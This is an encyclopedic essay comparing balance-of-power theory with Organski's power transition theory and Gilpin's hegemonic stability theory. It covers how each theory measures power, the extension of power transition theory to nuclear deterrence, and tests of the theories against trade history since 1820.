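# Power transition and hegemonic stability theories as rivals to balance-of-power theory

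## Balance-of-power theory and what its rivals deny

Balance-of-power theory, power transition theory and hegemonic stability theory are rival explanations of how the distribution of power among states affects war and peace. All three belong to realism, the school of international relations that sees states as the main actors in world politics and power as what they mostly compete for. They disagree about whether it is dangerous for one state to be much stronger than the rest. Balance-of-power theorists think it is, and expect the others to arm and ally against such a state. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite in 1958, that a state far ahead of its rivals keeps the peace and great wars come when a challenger catches up. Robert Gilpin reached a similar conclusion in 1981 from a theory of how leading states build and lose international orders. Dale Copeland argued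 in 2000 that the main danger comes from a strong state that expects to decline.

Governments would act very differently depending on which of these theories they believed. A follower of balance-of-power theory will try to stay level with its peers and stop any of them from getting ahead, as Miles Williams points out in *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter. A follower of power transition theory will try to keep a large lead and offer rising states concessions in proportion to their growth. Each policy could be disastrous if the other theory is correct. The same disagreement appears in current arguments about American strategy. Defense Priorities contends in *Grand strategy: The balance of power* that the United States unites its adversaries against it by pursuing primacy, while Organski's followers would see that primacy as a reason the great powers are not at war.

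### States without a government above them

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states to settle their disputes and enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its most systematic form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and he assumed little more than anarchy. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), John Mearsheimer reduces Waltz's assumptions to two, that states act under anarchy and that their primary aim is to survive.

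A state cannot be sure what its neighbours intend, and even a friendly government may fall next year, but it can roughly observe what its neighbours are able to do. A state strong enough to defeat all the others could take their territory or dictate their policies whenever it chose. The others therefore have reason to keep any state from becoming that strong, whatever its present rulers say they want. Much of the theory's appeal is that this reasoning does not require the strong state to be aggressive, so it offers a single explanation for both resistance to conquerors and suspicion of powerful states with no plans of conquest.

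States threatened by a stronger rival can balance internally, by building up their own forces, or externally, by allying with other states that fear the same rival. They could also join the stronger side, which realists call bandwagoning. This may benefit them for a while, but once the remaining rivals are gone, they are at the winner's mercy. Balancing coalitions often form late, and each member would like the others to bear the burden. Balance-of-power theorists answer that staying out becomes more dangerous as the strong state gets closer to dominance, so the coalition grows when it is most needed.

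Waltz was refining an older argument. In his realist work *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau called the balance of power "a necessary outgrowth of power politics" (quoted in Richard Little's chapter on the book). Morgenthau attributed it to statesmen's constant striving for more power. Waltz objected in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that this treats power as an end in itself. He saw power as a possibly useful means that a state can have too little or too much of. A weak state invites attack, and a very strong one frightens others into arming and combining against it.

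Neither account requires anyone to aim at a balance. Mearsheimer notes that in Waltz's theory, each state wants to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals. They cannot all succeed, and their competing efforts produce a rough equilibrium as a by-product, much as buyers and sellers each seeking a better deal produce a market price.

Waltz's theory assumes so little that it also has trouble explaining much. Anarchy has been present in nearly every year of modern history, in peace and in war, so it cannot explain why one occurs rather than the other. Jack Levy (2002) makes this criticism in *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, and adds that Waltz conceded that his theory explains why war recurs through the centuries but not why any particular war happens. Waltz did expect the number of great powers to matter, and thought a world with two was safer than a world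 with several, but that is a separate question from whether any two of them are equal. Mearsheimer, also a realist, goes further and finds the theory more convincing as an account of how states ought to behave than of how they have behaved.

### Two claims under one name

The phrase "balance of power" covers a policy, a condition and a theory, and writers slide between them. Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe*, complain that scholars agree neither on what the concept means nor on what the theory should explain. For the quarrel with Organski and Gilpin, two claims need keeping apart:

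- **Claim (a):** other states resist a bid for dominance, and the bid usually fails.
- **Claim (b):** equal power makes war less likely.

Most balance theorists would accept the first claim, but many never assert the second, and some come close to denying it. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international order, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that a balance of power serves mainly to preserve a system of independent states rather than to keep the peace, and he accepted that preserving the balance may require war. He credited the balance with having prevented a world empire, protected weak states from absorption by strong neighbours, and created the conditions in which diplomacy and international law could work.

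Claim (a) allows for war. According to Levy, balance theorists argue that the mechanism almost always prevents hegemony in one of two ways. Either the would-be hegemon foresees a coalition and holds back, or it goes ahead and the coalition defeats it. The second outcome counts as a success for the theory even if the war kills millions.

Claim (b) rests on a simpler argument about deterrence, that an attacker who faces an equal cannot count on winning and so does not attack. Moul, in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, calls "parity preserves peace" the common balance-of-power argument and contrasts it with Organski's opposing view. (Parity means rough equality; power transition authors usually have in mind a weaker state with at least 80% of the stronger one's power.) The opposing argument is also about deterrence. If one side is far stronger, the weak side does not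 dare to fight, and the strong side has no need to because it can get what it wants by asking. *The Balance of Power Paradox* presents both arguments and adds a complication to the second, which is that a weak state may see an opportunity when the strong one is already fighting someone else.

Logic alone does not settle claim (b), because power is hard to measure precisely. Two near-equals may both be cautious because neither is sure of victory, or both be confident because each judges itself the stronger. Moul describes a third theory of great power war that starts from this imprecision, as the balance argument does, but concludes, as Organski's does, that parity encourages war.

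Either claim can be true while the other is false. One possible world has five equally strong great powers that fight one another every few years. Whenever one pulls ahead, the other four combine and beat it back. The great powers' small neighbours give way to them without a fight. Claim (a) is true in this world because bids for dominance always fail, but claim (b) is false because the wars are all between equals. Another possible world has a single giant that nobody tries to resist. The lesser states, equal to each other, live in peace, and the only wars are the giant's attacks on the small states at its border. In this world claim (b) is true and claim (a) is false.

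Modern Europe looks more like the first world than the second. Levy lists Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler as rulers who drew coalitions against them, and none of them gained lasting control of the continent. Over the same five centuries, great powers fought wars against each other about once a decade on average. That frequency does not refute claim (b), because testing (b) requires comparing how often equal and unequal pairs of states fought. But it does show that the failure of Napoleon and Hitler does not support the idea that balanced power is peaceful, and that wars between equals do not refute the idea that states resist domination. Power transition theorists have mostly attacked claim (b), and much of their argument is compatible with claim (a).

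Claim (a) has two parts, and either can be true without the other. States may balance and still lose, and a bid for dominance may collapse without much balancing, because the conqueror overreached or ran out of money. Daniel Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, makes a finer distinction between balance-of-power theory proper, theories of why power ends up evenly spread, and theories of why states balance. After reviewing four books on the subject, Nexon concluded that international politics does not naturally tend toward an even spread of power. This judgement rests on a historical record much longer than that of modern Europe.

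### Hierarchy in place of anarchy

Organski and Gilpin reversed the prediction, and they also began from a different picture of international politics, in which hierarchy matters more than anarchy. There is still no world government, but states are ranked, and the one at the top does some of what a government would do. Levy groups these theories as "hegemonic realism". A leading state uses its strength to set up political and economic arrangements that suit it and make the system more stable. But economies grow at different rates, and in time another state catches up. A major war is most likely when the rising state is overtaking the declining leader.

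Balance-of-power theorists see a dominant power as an aberration that the system corrects, while power transition and hegemonic stability theorists see it as the usual state of affairs. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, the two sides expect different equilibria: Waltz expects competition to produce balances repeatedly, whereas his rivals expect it to produce one dominant power after another. Critics deny that such powers are common. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino 2009) finds that hegemony has almost never existed in Europe or in the wider international system, and that no state has been able for long to order the system to its liking at the other major powers' expense.

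Part of this dispute is about words. Levy observes that balance theorists usually mean land armies and hegemony over Europe, while their opponents mean finance, trade and navies on a world scale. Nineteenth-century Britain had the leading navy but a small army, and water separated it from the states that might have feared it, so balance theorists would not necessarily expect a coalition against it. Hegemonic theorists count Britain as the leader of the age. Both theories could then be right about their own systems. Europe could be most stable when military power is evenly spread, and the global economy most stable under one naval and commercial leader. The worst combination would be a global leader in decline while one state grows stronger on the continent. Levy finds this pattern in the wars of Louis XIV, which followed the decline of Dutch economic supremacy, and in the two world wars,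 which followed the decline of Britain's.

This reconciliation saves both theories only by narrowing their scope, and it gives no clear guidance about a state that leads on land, at sea and in the world economy at once. As Levy admits, scholars have done little to explain how the two systems interact.

The four theories differ as follows on the great wars.

| Theory | Which distribution of power is peaceful? | Who starts the great wars? | When? | Why? |
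|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Morgenthau, Waltz) | One in which no state can dominate the rest; for those who also accept claim (b), rough equality | A state bidding for dominance, or rivals caught in a spiral of mutual fear | When opposition looks weak, late or divided | No higher authority prevents it, and the counterweight has failed to deter |
| Power transition (Organski) | Preponderance of a dominant power | Usually a dissatisfied challenger | Around parity and overtaking | To bring its benefits from the order into line with its new power |
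| Hegemonic order (Gilpin) | A clear lead for the hegemon, under rules that match the real distribution of power | The challenger or the declining hegemon | When uneven growth has opened a gap between power and the rules | To decide who leads and who writes the rules |
| Preventive war by a declining power (Copeland) | A stable one, in which no leading state expects a deep decline | The strongest military power, once it expects to decline | While it still has a good chance of winning | War later would mean war from a weaker position |

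Organski and Copeland may name different aggressors for the same shift in power between the same two states. Copeland's theory depends on preventive war, which people often confuse with pre-emptive war. A state wages preventive war because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, even if nobody is about to attack it. A state wages pre-emptive war because it believes an enemy attack is imminent and wants to strike first.

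Levy cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as the clearest case of military action driven almost entirely by fear of a power shift. Even in that case, Levy thinks Israel would probably have held back under a different prime minister, or if Egypt had been building the reactor. Levy thinks the preventive motive leads to war only where states already have hostile relations or conflicting interests. On this view, predictions based only on power shifts would include far too many wars.

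### Measuring power and pairing states

Each of these theories needs a way to measure which country is stronger, and by how much. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the ability of A to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Measuring that requires knowing what B would have done if A had left it alone, which is nearly impossible to find out for countries. Morgenthau instead listed nine ingredients of national power, from geography and industrial capacity to national morale and the quality of diplomacy, and researchers have kept the ones they can count.

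The simplest measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, which stands in for the resources a government could turn into military force. The commonest in the study of war is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC score, from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars and states. It combines six indicators: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each indicator one divides the state's figure by the world total, and the score is the average of the six shares:

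CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A CINC score of 0.2 means that a state holds, on average, a fifth of the world's total across the index's six components. An invented state with 30% of the world's military spending, 6% of its soldiers, 6% of its steel, 18% of its energy use, 5% of its people and 7% of its city dwellers would score 0.12, because its shares add up to 72%. A second invented state with 10%, 12%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 18% would score 0.20, although it spends only a third as much on its armed forces. The index counts population twice, through total population and city population, and does not measure technology directly.

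Whether and when China overtook the United States depends on how one measures power. China's CINC score passed the American score in the mid-1990s, when the American economy was still about nine times the size of China's at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy became larger in the mid-2010s. At market exchange rates, it is still smaller in 2026. Depending on the measure, someone testing whether overtaking leads to war could therefore count the same peaceful years as evidence against power transition theory or as no test of it.

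Williams compared many of the available measures of power and reports that they correlate strongly and that the choice between them seldom makes a massive difference to a study. Almost any index will rank the United States above Belgium. But power transition theory depends on when one leading state overtakes another, and two indices can give similar results for nearly every country yet put that moment decades apart.

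Newer measures are meant to fix problems with the older ones. In 2020, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed subtracting from GDP what a country must spend to keep its population at subsistence level, since a government cannot spend that part on weapons. In 2019, Carroll and Kenkel trained a statistical model on past conflicts to estimate, from the components of CINC, the chance that one state would defeat another. All of these measures are still proxies, and none includes the morale and diplomacy on Morgenthau's list.

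Once each state has a score, researchers usually compare states two at a time. A pair of states is a dyad, and the usual unit of analysis is the dyad-year, which is one pair in a single year, such as France and Germany in 1905. Five great powers make 10 dyads, and 190 states make 17,955. For each dyad-year, the researcher records the ratio of the two scores, whether a conflict began, and other things that affect the opportunity to fight, such as distance and a shared border. These controls matter because most of the pairs could hardly fight even if they wanted to.

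A directed dataset lists each pair of states twice, for example once with France as the possible attacker and once with Germany. An undirected dataset lists each pair once and records only whether the two fought. Undirected data suit claim (b), which is about whether a pair fights, but the question of who starts the war needs directed data. Williams ran nearly the same analysis on both kinds of data, using records from 1816 to 2014. One version favoured balance-of-power theory and the other favoured power transition theory. Both kinds of data also split a coalition of four states against a fifth into separate pairs, so a method well suited to claim (b) can miss the collective resistance that claim (a) is about.

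## Organski's power transition theory

Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, well before researchers had CINC scores or dyad-year data to test it. A second edition followed in 1968. He then tested and amended the theory with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), and the two restated its assumptions in a 1989 essay, *The Power Transition*.

Organski thought balance-of-power theory described a world that no longer existed. Before the industrial revolution, economies grew so slowly that a ruler who wanted more power had to conquer territory or find allies, and neighbours could restore the balance by the same means. Industry allowed a country to multiply its power within a few decades without taking anything from anyone. Organski meant power transition theory to cover only the period when some countries have industrialised and others have not, and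 expected a fully industrial world to need a different theory.

### The pyramid of powers

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid in which states are ranked only by their power. One dominant power stands at the top. Below it are a few great powers that could one day rival it, then a larger number of middle powers that matter mainly in their own regions, and finally many small powers at the base.

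States also differ in how satisfied they are with the existing order, meaning the rules of trade and finance, the borders, and the informal understandings about whose wishes count. The dominant power shaped these arrangements, and the states that supported it benefit from them. States lower in the pyramid are less often satisfied, but most of the dissatisfied ones are too weak to act on their grievances. Organski worried instead about great powers that grew strong only after others had settled the order and divided its benefits. Germany and Japan before the Second World War were leading examples.

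In Organski's theory, peace depends on the combined strength of the dominant power and the satisfied great powers that support it. Peace is at risk once a dissatisfied great power nears parity with the dominant one and has a fair chance of winning a war over its demands.

The theory is somewhat unclear about whom the challenger has to match. A challenger as strong as the dominant power is still on the weaker side if the other satisfied great powers support the dominant power. If this coalition does as much to keep the peace as Organski supposed, parity between the top two states should be less dangerous than the theory suggests. Tests that compare only those two would then leave out part of the explanation.

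In Organski's theory, parity alone is not enough to cause war. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and Organski argued that this was because it accepted the British-led order. The two countries had similar institutions, and the United States could prosper under the existing rules. This explanation is plausible, but it is useful only if researchers can tell a satisfied state from a dissatisfied one before knowing whether it went to war. Power transition theorists have proposed several indicators of dissatisfaction for this purpose.

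### Growth from within

Organski divided a country's development into three stages:

- **Potential power.** The country is agricultural and poor, and its government has little reach into the villages. A large population gives it the makings of great power but little power yet.
- **Transitional growth.** Industry spreads, people move to the cities, and output per head rises fast. The government learns to tax, conscript and organise its population. The country gains quickly on those that industrialised earlier, and also on those that have not started.
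- **Power maturity.** The country is rich and goes on growing, but more slowly. Its power increases in absolute terms while its share of world power may fall, because other countries are in their own period of rapid growth.

Countries enter the second stage at different dates, so their ranking keeps changing. Britain industrialised first and led for a time with a modest population, and larger countries followed. In the long run population limits a country's power, because a mature country cannot grow much faster than its peers. Organski concluded in 1958 that China would become the most powerful country in the world and that only the date was in doubt.

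Organski's followers later condensed this account into a formula:

Power = population × output per head × relative political capacity

The first two terms multiply to give GDP. Relative political capacity measures how well a government extracts resources from its society. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the taxes a government collects by the taxes a typical government would collect from a similar economy. A score of 1 is average, and a government with a score of 0.8 raises a fifth less than expected. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler used an earlier version of this measure to explain how a poor country like North Vietnam could hold out against opponents with far more wealth behind them. The measure doesn't show whether a government spends the money well, and tax figures are a poor guide to the capacity of a state that commands labour and factories directly.

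An invented example shows how the terms work together. A mature leader has 100 million people, output per head of $40,000 and a political capacity of 1.0. A latecomer has 400 million people, output per head of $5,000 and a capacity of 0.8.

Leader: 100 million × $40,000 × 1.0 = $4.0 trillion

Latecomer: 400 million × $5,000 × 0.8 = $1.6 trillion

The latecomer has 40% of the leader's power. Suppose both populations stay constant, output per head grows by 2% a year in the leader and 6% in the latecomer, and the latecomer's government raises its capacity to 1.0 during the first decade. The latecomer passes the 80% threshold after about 12 years and draws level after 18. Its people are then a quarter as rich as the leader's, at about $14,300 a head against $57,100. If its government's capacity had stayed at 0.8, drawing level would have taken nearly 24 years.

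Allies do not help the leader for long. If it recruits a partner a quarter as powerful as itself, also growing at 2%, the two stay ahead of the latecomer for about six more years. Each further partner adds less time than the last, and eventually the leader runs out of partners. Organski also doubted that alliances were flexible enough to solve the problem. States usually ally because they have similar interests in the order, and they do not change sides whenever balancing would require it. He treated alliances as fairly stable groupings whose strength changes gradually with differences in growth.

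This part of the theory is persuasive about Britain's long relative decline and China's rise. It is less helpful for shifts with other causes, such as conquest, the break-up of a state, or a war that ruins one great power and enriches another. The growth rates in the example are also assumptions, and a real latecomer may stall at middle income before overtaking the leader.

### Net gains and the satisfied leader

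Growth makes a challenger able to fight but does not explain why it would want to. Kugler and Organski's 1989 essay explains the motive by replacing Morgenthau's assumption that states strive for ever more power. Kugler and Organski assumed instead that a state tries to maximise its net gains, meaning what it gains from a course of action minus what it loses by it. Such a state may be content in second or fifth place if the order serves it well, whereas a state that wanted as much power as possible would regard every stronger state as a problem. In the theory, satisfied great powers therefore support the dominant power, while balance theorists would expect them to combine against it.

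The reasoning comes down to a simple comparison. Let *B* be what a state would gain by rewriting the rules, *p* its chance of winning a war over them, and *C* the cost of the war. Fighting pays only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

A dissatisfied state has a large *B*, but while it is weak, its *p* is close to zero. Growth raises *p*. If *B* is 100 and *C* is 40, war starts to look worthwhile once the chance of winning passes 40%, somewhere near parity. For a satisfied state, *B* is close to zero, and no amount of growth makes war attractive. Parity and dissatisfaction are therefore both necessary for war.

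The dominant power has the smallest *B* because it wrote the rules. The theory therefore does not expect it to attack, even at the height of its strength, when it would be most likely to win. This is one of the theory's bolder claims, and it depends heavily on looking only at the present. A dominant power that is satisfied today may still have a great deal to lose if it expects to be overtaken, because it then has to compare war with living in twenty years under an order that another state may have written.

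Power transition theorists have a partial answer in *The War Ledger*, where Organski and Kugler found that great powers defeated in the world wars returned to their earlier path of growth within about twenty years. They called this recovery the phoenix factor. If even total defeat sets a country back only that long, a leader that fights a preventive war suffers enormous losses just to delay being overtaken. But a frightened government may think a twenty-year delay is well worth those losses, and Copeland's theory is built on that possibility.

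### Parity in nuclear arms

Nuclear weapons ought to change the comparison, because they make *C* enormous. Bernard Brodie, the American strategist who founded the study of nuclear deterrence, argued in 1946 that the certainty of retaliation would make attacking pointless. Many later strategists concluded that two states able to destroy each other are safe from each other, and safest when they are equally powerful. Zagare, a deterrence theorist, sees this argument as a way of rescuing balance-of-power theory. As evidence grew that states had fought both world wars at parity, the theory's defenders added the cost of war as a variable. They could then argue that parity, which had failed to keep the peace in 1914 and 1939, could still do so once war had become unbearable.

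Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, rejected this and extended Organski's theory to nuclear arms. They followed a rising challenger through five stages:

| Stage | Nuclear balance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dominant power is preponderant | The challenger yields to any demand |
| 2 | The dominant power is superior | Peace: the challenger can resist demands but cannot impose its own |
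| 3 | Parity | Either stable deterrence or war |
| 4 | The challenger is superior | The challenger presses its demands, and war may follow |
| 5 | The challenger is preponderant | The former leader yields |

They used "preponderance" to mean that the weaker side could hardly retaliate at all, "superiority" to mean that the stronger side could prevail but only with heavy losses, and "parity" to mean that each side could destroy the other. The gap in strength is the same in stages 2 and 4, but stage 2 is peaceful because the satisfied state has the advantage, while stage 4 is dangerous because the dissatisfied state has it.

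To find out when parity leads to war, they modelled the two states as players in a game. Each player either challenges the existing order or leaves it alone, and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The dominant power's ranking comes first in each cell.

| | Challenger leaves the order alone | Challenger challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant power leaves the order alone** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
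| **Dominant power challenges** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player would most like to win unopposed (ranked 4), and each would rather fight than give in. A player who thinks only one move ahead does better by challenging, whatever the other does, so the two end up in conflict. Kugler and Zagare assumed that players think further ahead. The challenger then sees that the dominant power will resist and that a challenge will lead to conflict instead of victory. Because the challenger prefers the existing order (ranked 3) to conflict (ranked 2), deterrence holds.

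Peace at parity can fail when the challenger is willing to run risks. In the model, such a player overrates its own strength and wrongly believes that the dominant power would give in rather than fight. It challenges, the dominant power resists, and they end up in a war that the challenger did not expect. Peace survives if neither player is a risk-taker, or if the risk-taker is satisfied with the order. A dissatisfied risk-taker gets what it wants without a war if its opponent is cautious; otherwise, war follows.

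The model's treatment of risk is questionable because its risk-takers get the odds wrong, whereas decision theorists usually use the term for people who accept a gamble knowing the odds. Kugler and Zagare defended this shortcut by arguing that both kinds of player are readier to fight, but it means that the wars in their model come from misjudgement. Parity matters because at that point a small misjudgement about relative strength changes a player's decision.

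They also had to explain why an enormous *C* does not settle the matter, as Brodie thought it did. They assumed that leaders still weigh marginal gains and losses, as they did before 1945, even when the absolute losses would be vast. As evidence, they pointed out that every American president since Kennedy had worried about a "missile gap" or a "window of vulnerability", and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had opposed Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences. These examples show that leaders care about small advantages when they buy weapons, but not that a leader would accept the destruction of several cities to obtain one. On this point Brodie's followers have the stronger argument.

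The two theories have opposite implications for the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz and some other deterrence theorists argued that it could make the world safer by giving more pairs of rivals a reason for restraint. For Kugler and Zagare, every new nuclear state that reaches parity with a rival creates another pair in which a dissatisfied risk-taker could start a war. Two nuclear powers form one pair and nine form 36, though many of those pairs have no quarrel. Kugler and Zagare did not recommend a race for superiority either, because they thought that failed attempts to get ahead destroyed trust and that equality was the most stable point within the transition itself. They proposed a political settlement that gave both sides more reason to value the existing order.

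### The peace between the superpowers

The most obvious evidence against the nuclear extension is that the Soviet Union, a nuclear-armed and openly dissatisfied great power, never fought a major war with the United States. Kugler and Zagare replied that their theory predicted peace until about 1974, when the United States lost its nuclear advantage. After that, they argued, parity made war possible but not certain, and peace would last as long as Soviet leaders avoided serious risks. Power transition theorists can add that the Soviet economy never came near 80% of the American one, so the two countries were never at parity in overall power.

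The first reply has some merit, because it leaves only about fifteen years of nuclear parity before the Soviet collapse, too short a time to prove that parity is safe. The second is weaker. Unless somebody measures leaders' attitudes to risk separately, a theorist can explain any outcome at parity by calling leaders who fight risk-takers and leaders who don't cautious. Kugler and Zagare planned to measure these attitudes but left it for later work. The argument about the economy defines parity by total output, whereas the nuclear model defines it by the ability to destroy. The same years therefore count as parity in one version of the theory and as American preponderance in the other, and a theorist can choose whichever fits.

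An earlier article, Kugler, Organski and Fox's *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (1980), went further and questioned whether nuclear deterrence had any effect. If nuclear weapons frighten opponents, they should work best against states that have none, but the article listed cases in which they failed to deter such states. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950 with no nuclear weapons of its own and an ally that could not reach American targets. The article also asked why, if fear of nuclear war made the Soviet Union back down in the Cuban missile crisis, the same fear did not restrain the United States.

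*The War Ledger* then tested deterrence indirectly, on the assumption that a state relying on it must keep up with its rival's arsenal. If so, each superpower's spending on nuclear forces should respond to the other's. The alternative was that budgets grew for domestic reasons, as bureaucracies pushed for increases over the previous year's figure. The book reported little sign that the two sides were racing each other. Even if that is right, it does not prove that deterrence was absent, because a country with enough weapons to survive a first strike and retaliate can deter an attack without matching every addition to its rival's forces.

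The Berlin and Korean cases also count against Kugler and Zagare's five stages. The challenger is supposed to yield in the first stage, but China attacked in 1950, when it was about as far behind the United States in output and weapons as a large country could be. A defender of the theory can say that Organski meant to explain wars for control of the whole system, and Korea was not one. That is reasonable, but then the claim that preponderance keeps the peace also applies only to those wars.

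The split between the Soviet Union and China in the 1960s poses a similar problem. The Soviet Union did not strike China while China's arsenal was small. Kugler and Zagare argued that ordinary deterrence theory could attribute this to little but luck, because the Soviet Union was plainly a dissatisfied power. But in their own model, a dissatisfied state with such a lead imposes its will on the weaker one, and China did not submit.

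### Progress and repair

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy assessed four decades of this work using a method from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members will not give up, surrounded by hypotheses that they adjust when the evidence goes against them. An adjustment is progressive if it leads to new predictions that prove correct, and degenerating if it only explains away the awkward result. DiCicco and Levy judged power transition theory generally progressive, with signs of degeneration in some areas.

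They counted Douglas Lemke's multiple hierarchy model as a success. The original theory applies to very few cases. Lebow and Valentino call power transitions "remarkably rare", and Kugler and Zagare estimated that the great powers had spent less than 5% of the previous hundred years in one. Lemke proposed that regions such as South America and the Middle East have small pyramids of their own, each with a local dominant power and local challengers, and that the same combination of parity and dissatisfaction should lead to war there. Organski had not proposed this, and the extension gave the theory many new cases that could prove it wrong, as a progressive change should.

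The signs of degeneration concerned when these wars happen, who starts them, and what causes them. On timing, Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. *The War Ledger* put the wars after the overtaking, and Organski and Kugler then explained that a challenger facing the leader's whole coalition will wait until it is slightly stronger. Later tests reopened the question of timing. Neither date fits easily with the assumption of net gains. A challenger that attacks early accepts worse odds than it would have a few years later. One that attacks just after overtaking could also do better by waiting, since in Kugler and Zagare's fifth stage the former leader gives way without a war.

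The theory predicts that the challenger starts the war largely because it assumes the leader is satisfied. Without that assumption, the leader might strike first. Kugler and Zagare briefly considered a dissatisfied dominant power. They found that it would press its demands unless it was averse to risk, and that war would follow if the weaker state was a risk-taker. They set the case aside because most writers on the subject assumed the leader was satisfied.

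The causal mechanism is the hardest of the three to repair. Growth is slow and visible, so both governments in the worked example would have more than a decade's notice of the overtaking. The leader could give the latecomer a little more influence each year, in step with its power, so that no large grievance built up. Both sides would avoid the losses of a war. Organski's theory identifies which states have something to fight about and when they are able to fight, but it does not explain why they would fail to reach such a bargain. Some stakes might be hard to divide, or the leader might not trust a state that will soon be strong enough to demand more.

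## Gilpin and the theory of hegemonic stability

Gilpin, like Organski, thought that great wars come when power has shifted away from the state that built the existing international order. He set out this theory in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) and restated it in a 1988 essay. Textbooks usually call it hegemonic stability theory, a name that also covers the claim that the world economy stays open and stable only while one state is far more powerful than the rest. This economic claim could be true even if preponderance did nothing to prevent war, and vice versa. Gilpin believed both claims, which is one reason people treat them as one.

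### The economic theory

The economic claim began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long because the world economy lacked a leader. Britain had led it before 1914 but was no longer able to after the First World War, and the United States, which was able to, was unwilling. As Benjamin Cohen, who taught alongside Gilpin at Princeton, recalls in a chapter of Danspeckgruber's *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (2012), Kindleberger held that the world economy needs "one stabilizer", a state that keeps its market open in a recession and supplies cash in a panic.

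Kindleberger thought a single state had to provide stability because stability is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. A small country knows that its own contribution will make hardly any difference, so it waits for others to act, and they wait too. A hegemon is so large that its own share of the benefit can exceed the whole cost of providing stability. When it does, the hegemon will provide it even though the others free ride.

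Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, gave the leader a more selfish motive. He assumed that states want income, growth, social stability and political power, and asked how free trade affects each. A large, advanced economy trades only a small part of what it produces, and its workers can move fairly easily between industries, so foreign competition disrupts it less. Its government can also threaten to close its market, because closure would hurt its partners more. Small states accept openness because they gain so much income from trade. Medium-sized states may need inducements or pressure, which a hegemon can supply. Without a hegemon, a few large states at different levels of development will probably keep their markets closed.

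Gilpin's view was close to Krasner's. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, contrast it with Kindleberger's. Kindleberger assumed that all countries want a stable, open world economy and merely fail to organise it. Krasner and Gilpin thought a state may refuse openness, even when trade would make it richer, because a rival would gain more. Their version has the advantage of explaining why the open economy after 1945 stopped at the edge of the Soviet bloc.

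### Trade under British and American leadership

Krasner tested the theory on trade since 1820. He counted a period as one of opening when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income, and countries traded less within regional blocs. The three measures did not always agree, but he combined them to compare six periods:

| Period | Position of the leading economy | Trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
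| 1820–1879 | Britain is rising | Opens | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain begins to slip | Closes modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slips further | Opens | No |
| 1919–1939 | The United States is strongest | Closes | No |
| 1945–1960 | The United States is far ahead | Opens | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | The American lead shrinks | Opens | No |

The theory explains three periods out of six, which is a modest success, and one of the three is doubtful. By Krasner's figures, Britain's share of world trade was 2.2 times that of its nearest rival in 1880, and the ratio was almost the same in 1890, while its lead in foreign investment grew between 1880 and 1900. British income per head and total output did fall relative to America's. But the tariffs of the 1880s have a simpler explanation, which Krasner himself gives as the trigger. New railways brought cheap grain from the American Midwest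 to the coast, and European governments protected their farmers from it.

It is also unclear whether Britain was a hegemon by the usual measures. Britain led in commerce and finance, but it did not have the largest total output at any time in the second half of the century. The American economy was already larger by 1860, and Britain could neither persuade nor force the United States to lower its tariffs.

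The years between the world wars are the hardest for the theory to explain. In 1928 the American share of world trade was only 26% larger than Britain's, so perhaps the United States was not yet strong enough to lead. But the theory expects a rising leader to favour openness, and the United States raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner explained the periods that didn't fit by adding a delay. Governments rarely rethink trade policy until a catastrophe forces them to, and meanwhile their old policies create groups that defend them. London's bankers kept Britain committed to openness after 1900, and industries that had enjoyed a century of protection kept Congress protectionist in the 1920s. This account is plausible as history, but it gives the theory too much leeway, because a delay of unspecified length can make almost any sequence fit. Webb and Krasner conceded that nobody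 had analysed the delays systematically.

A better test came after the mid-1970s. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that American scholars put hegemony at the centre of debate just when their own country's dominance seemed to be fading. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that the world economy would become less open, a prediction that Webb and Krasner later checked. American output had fallen from 58% of the total for the OECD, a group of rich market economies, in 1953 to 40% in 1970, and then stayed at about that level until 1986. World trade grew faster than world output in every period they examined up to 1987, and America's own trade rose from 11% of its output in 1970 to 22% in 1987. Non-tariff barriers may have increased, and exchange rates became less stable. Even so, Webb and Krasner concluded that the world economy had "remained too open" for anyone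 to maintain both that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States had ceased to be one.

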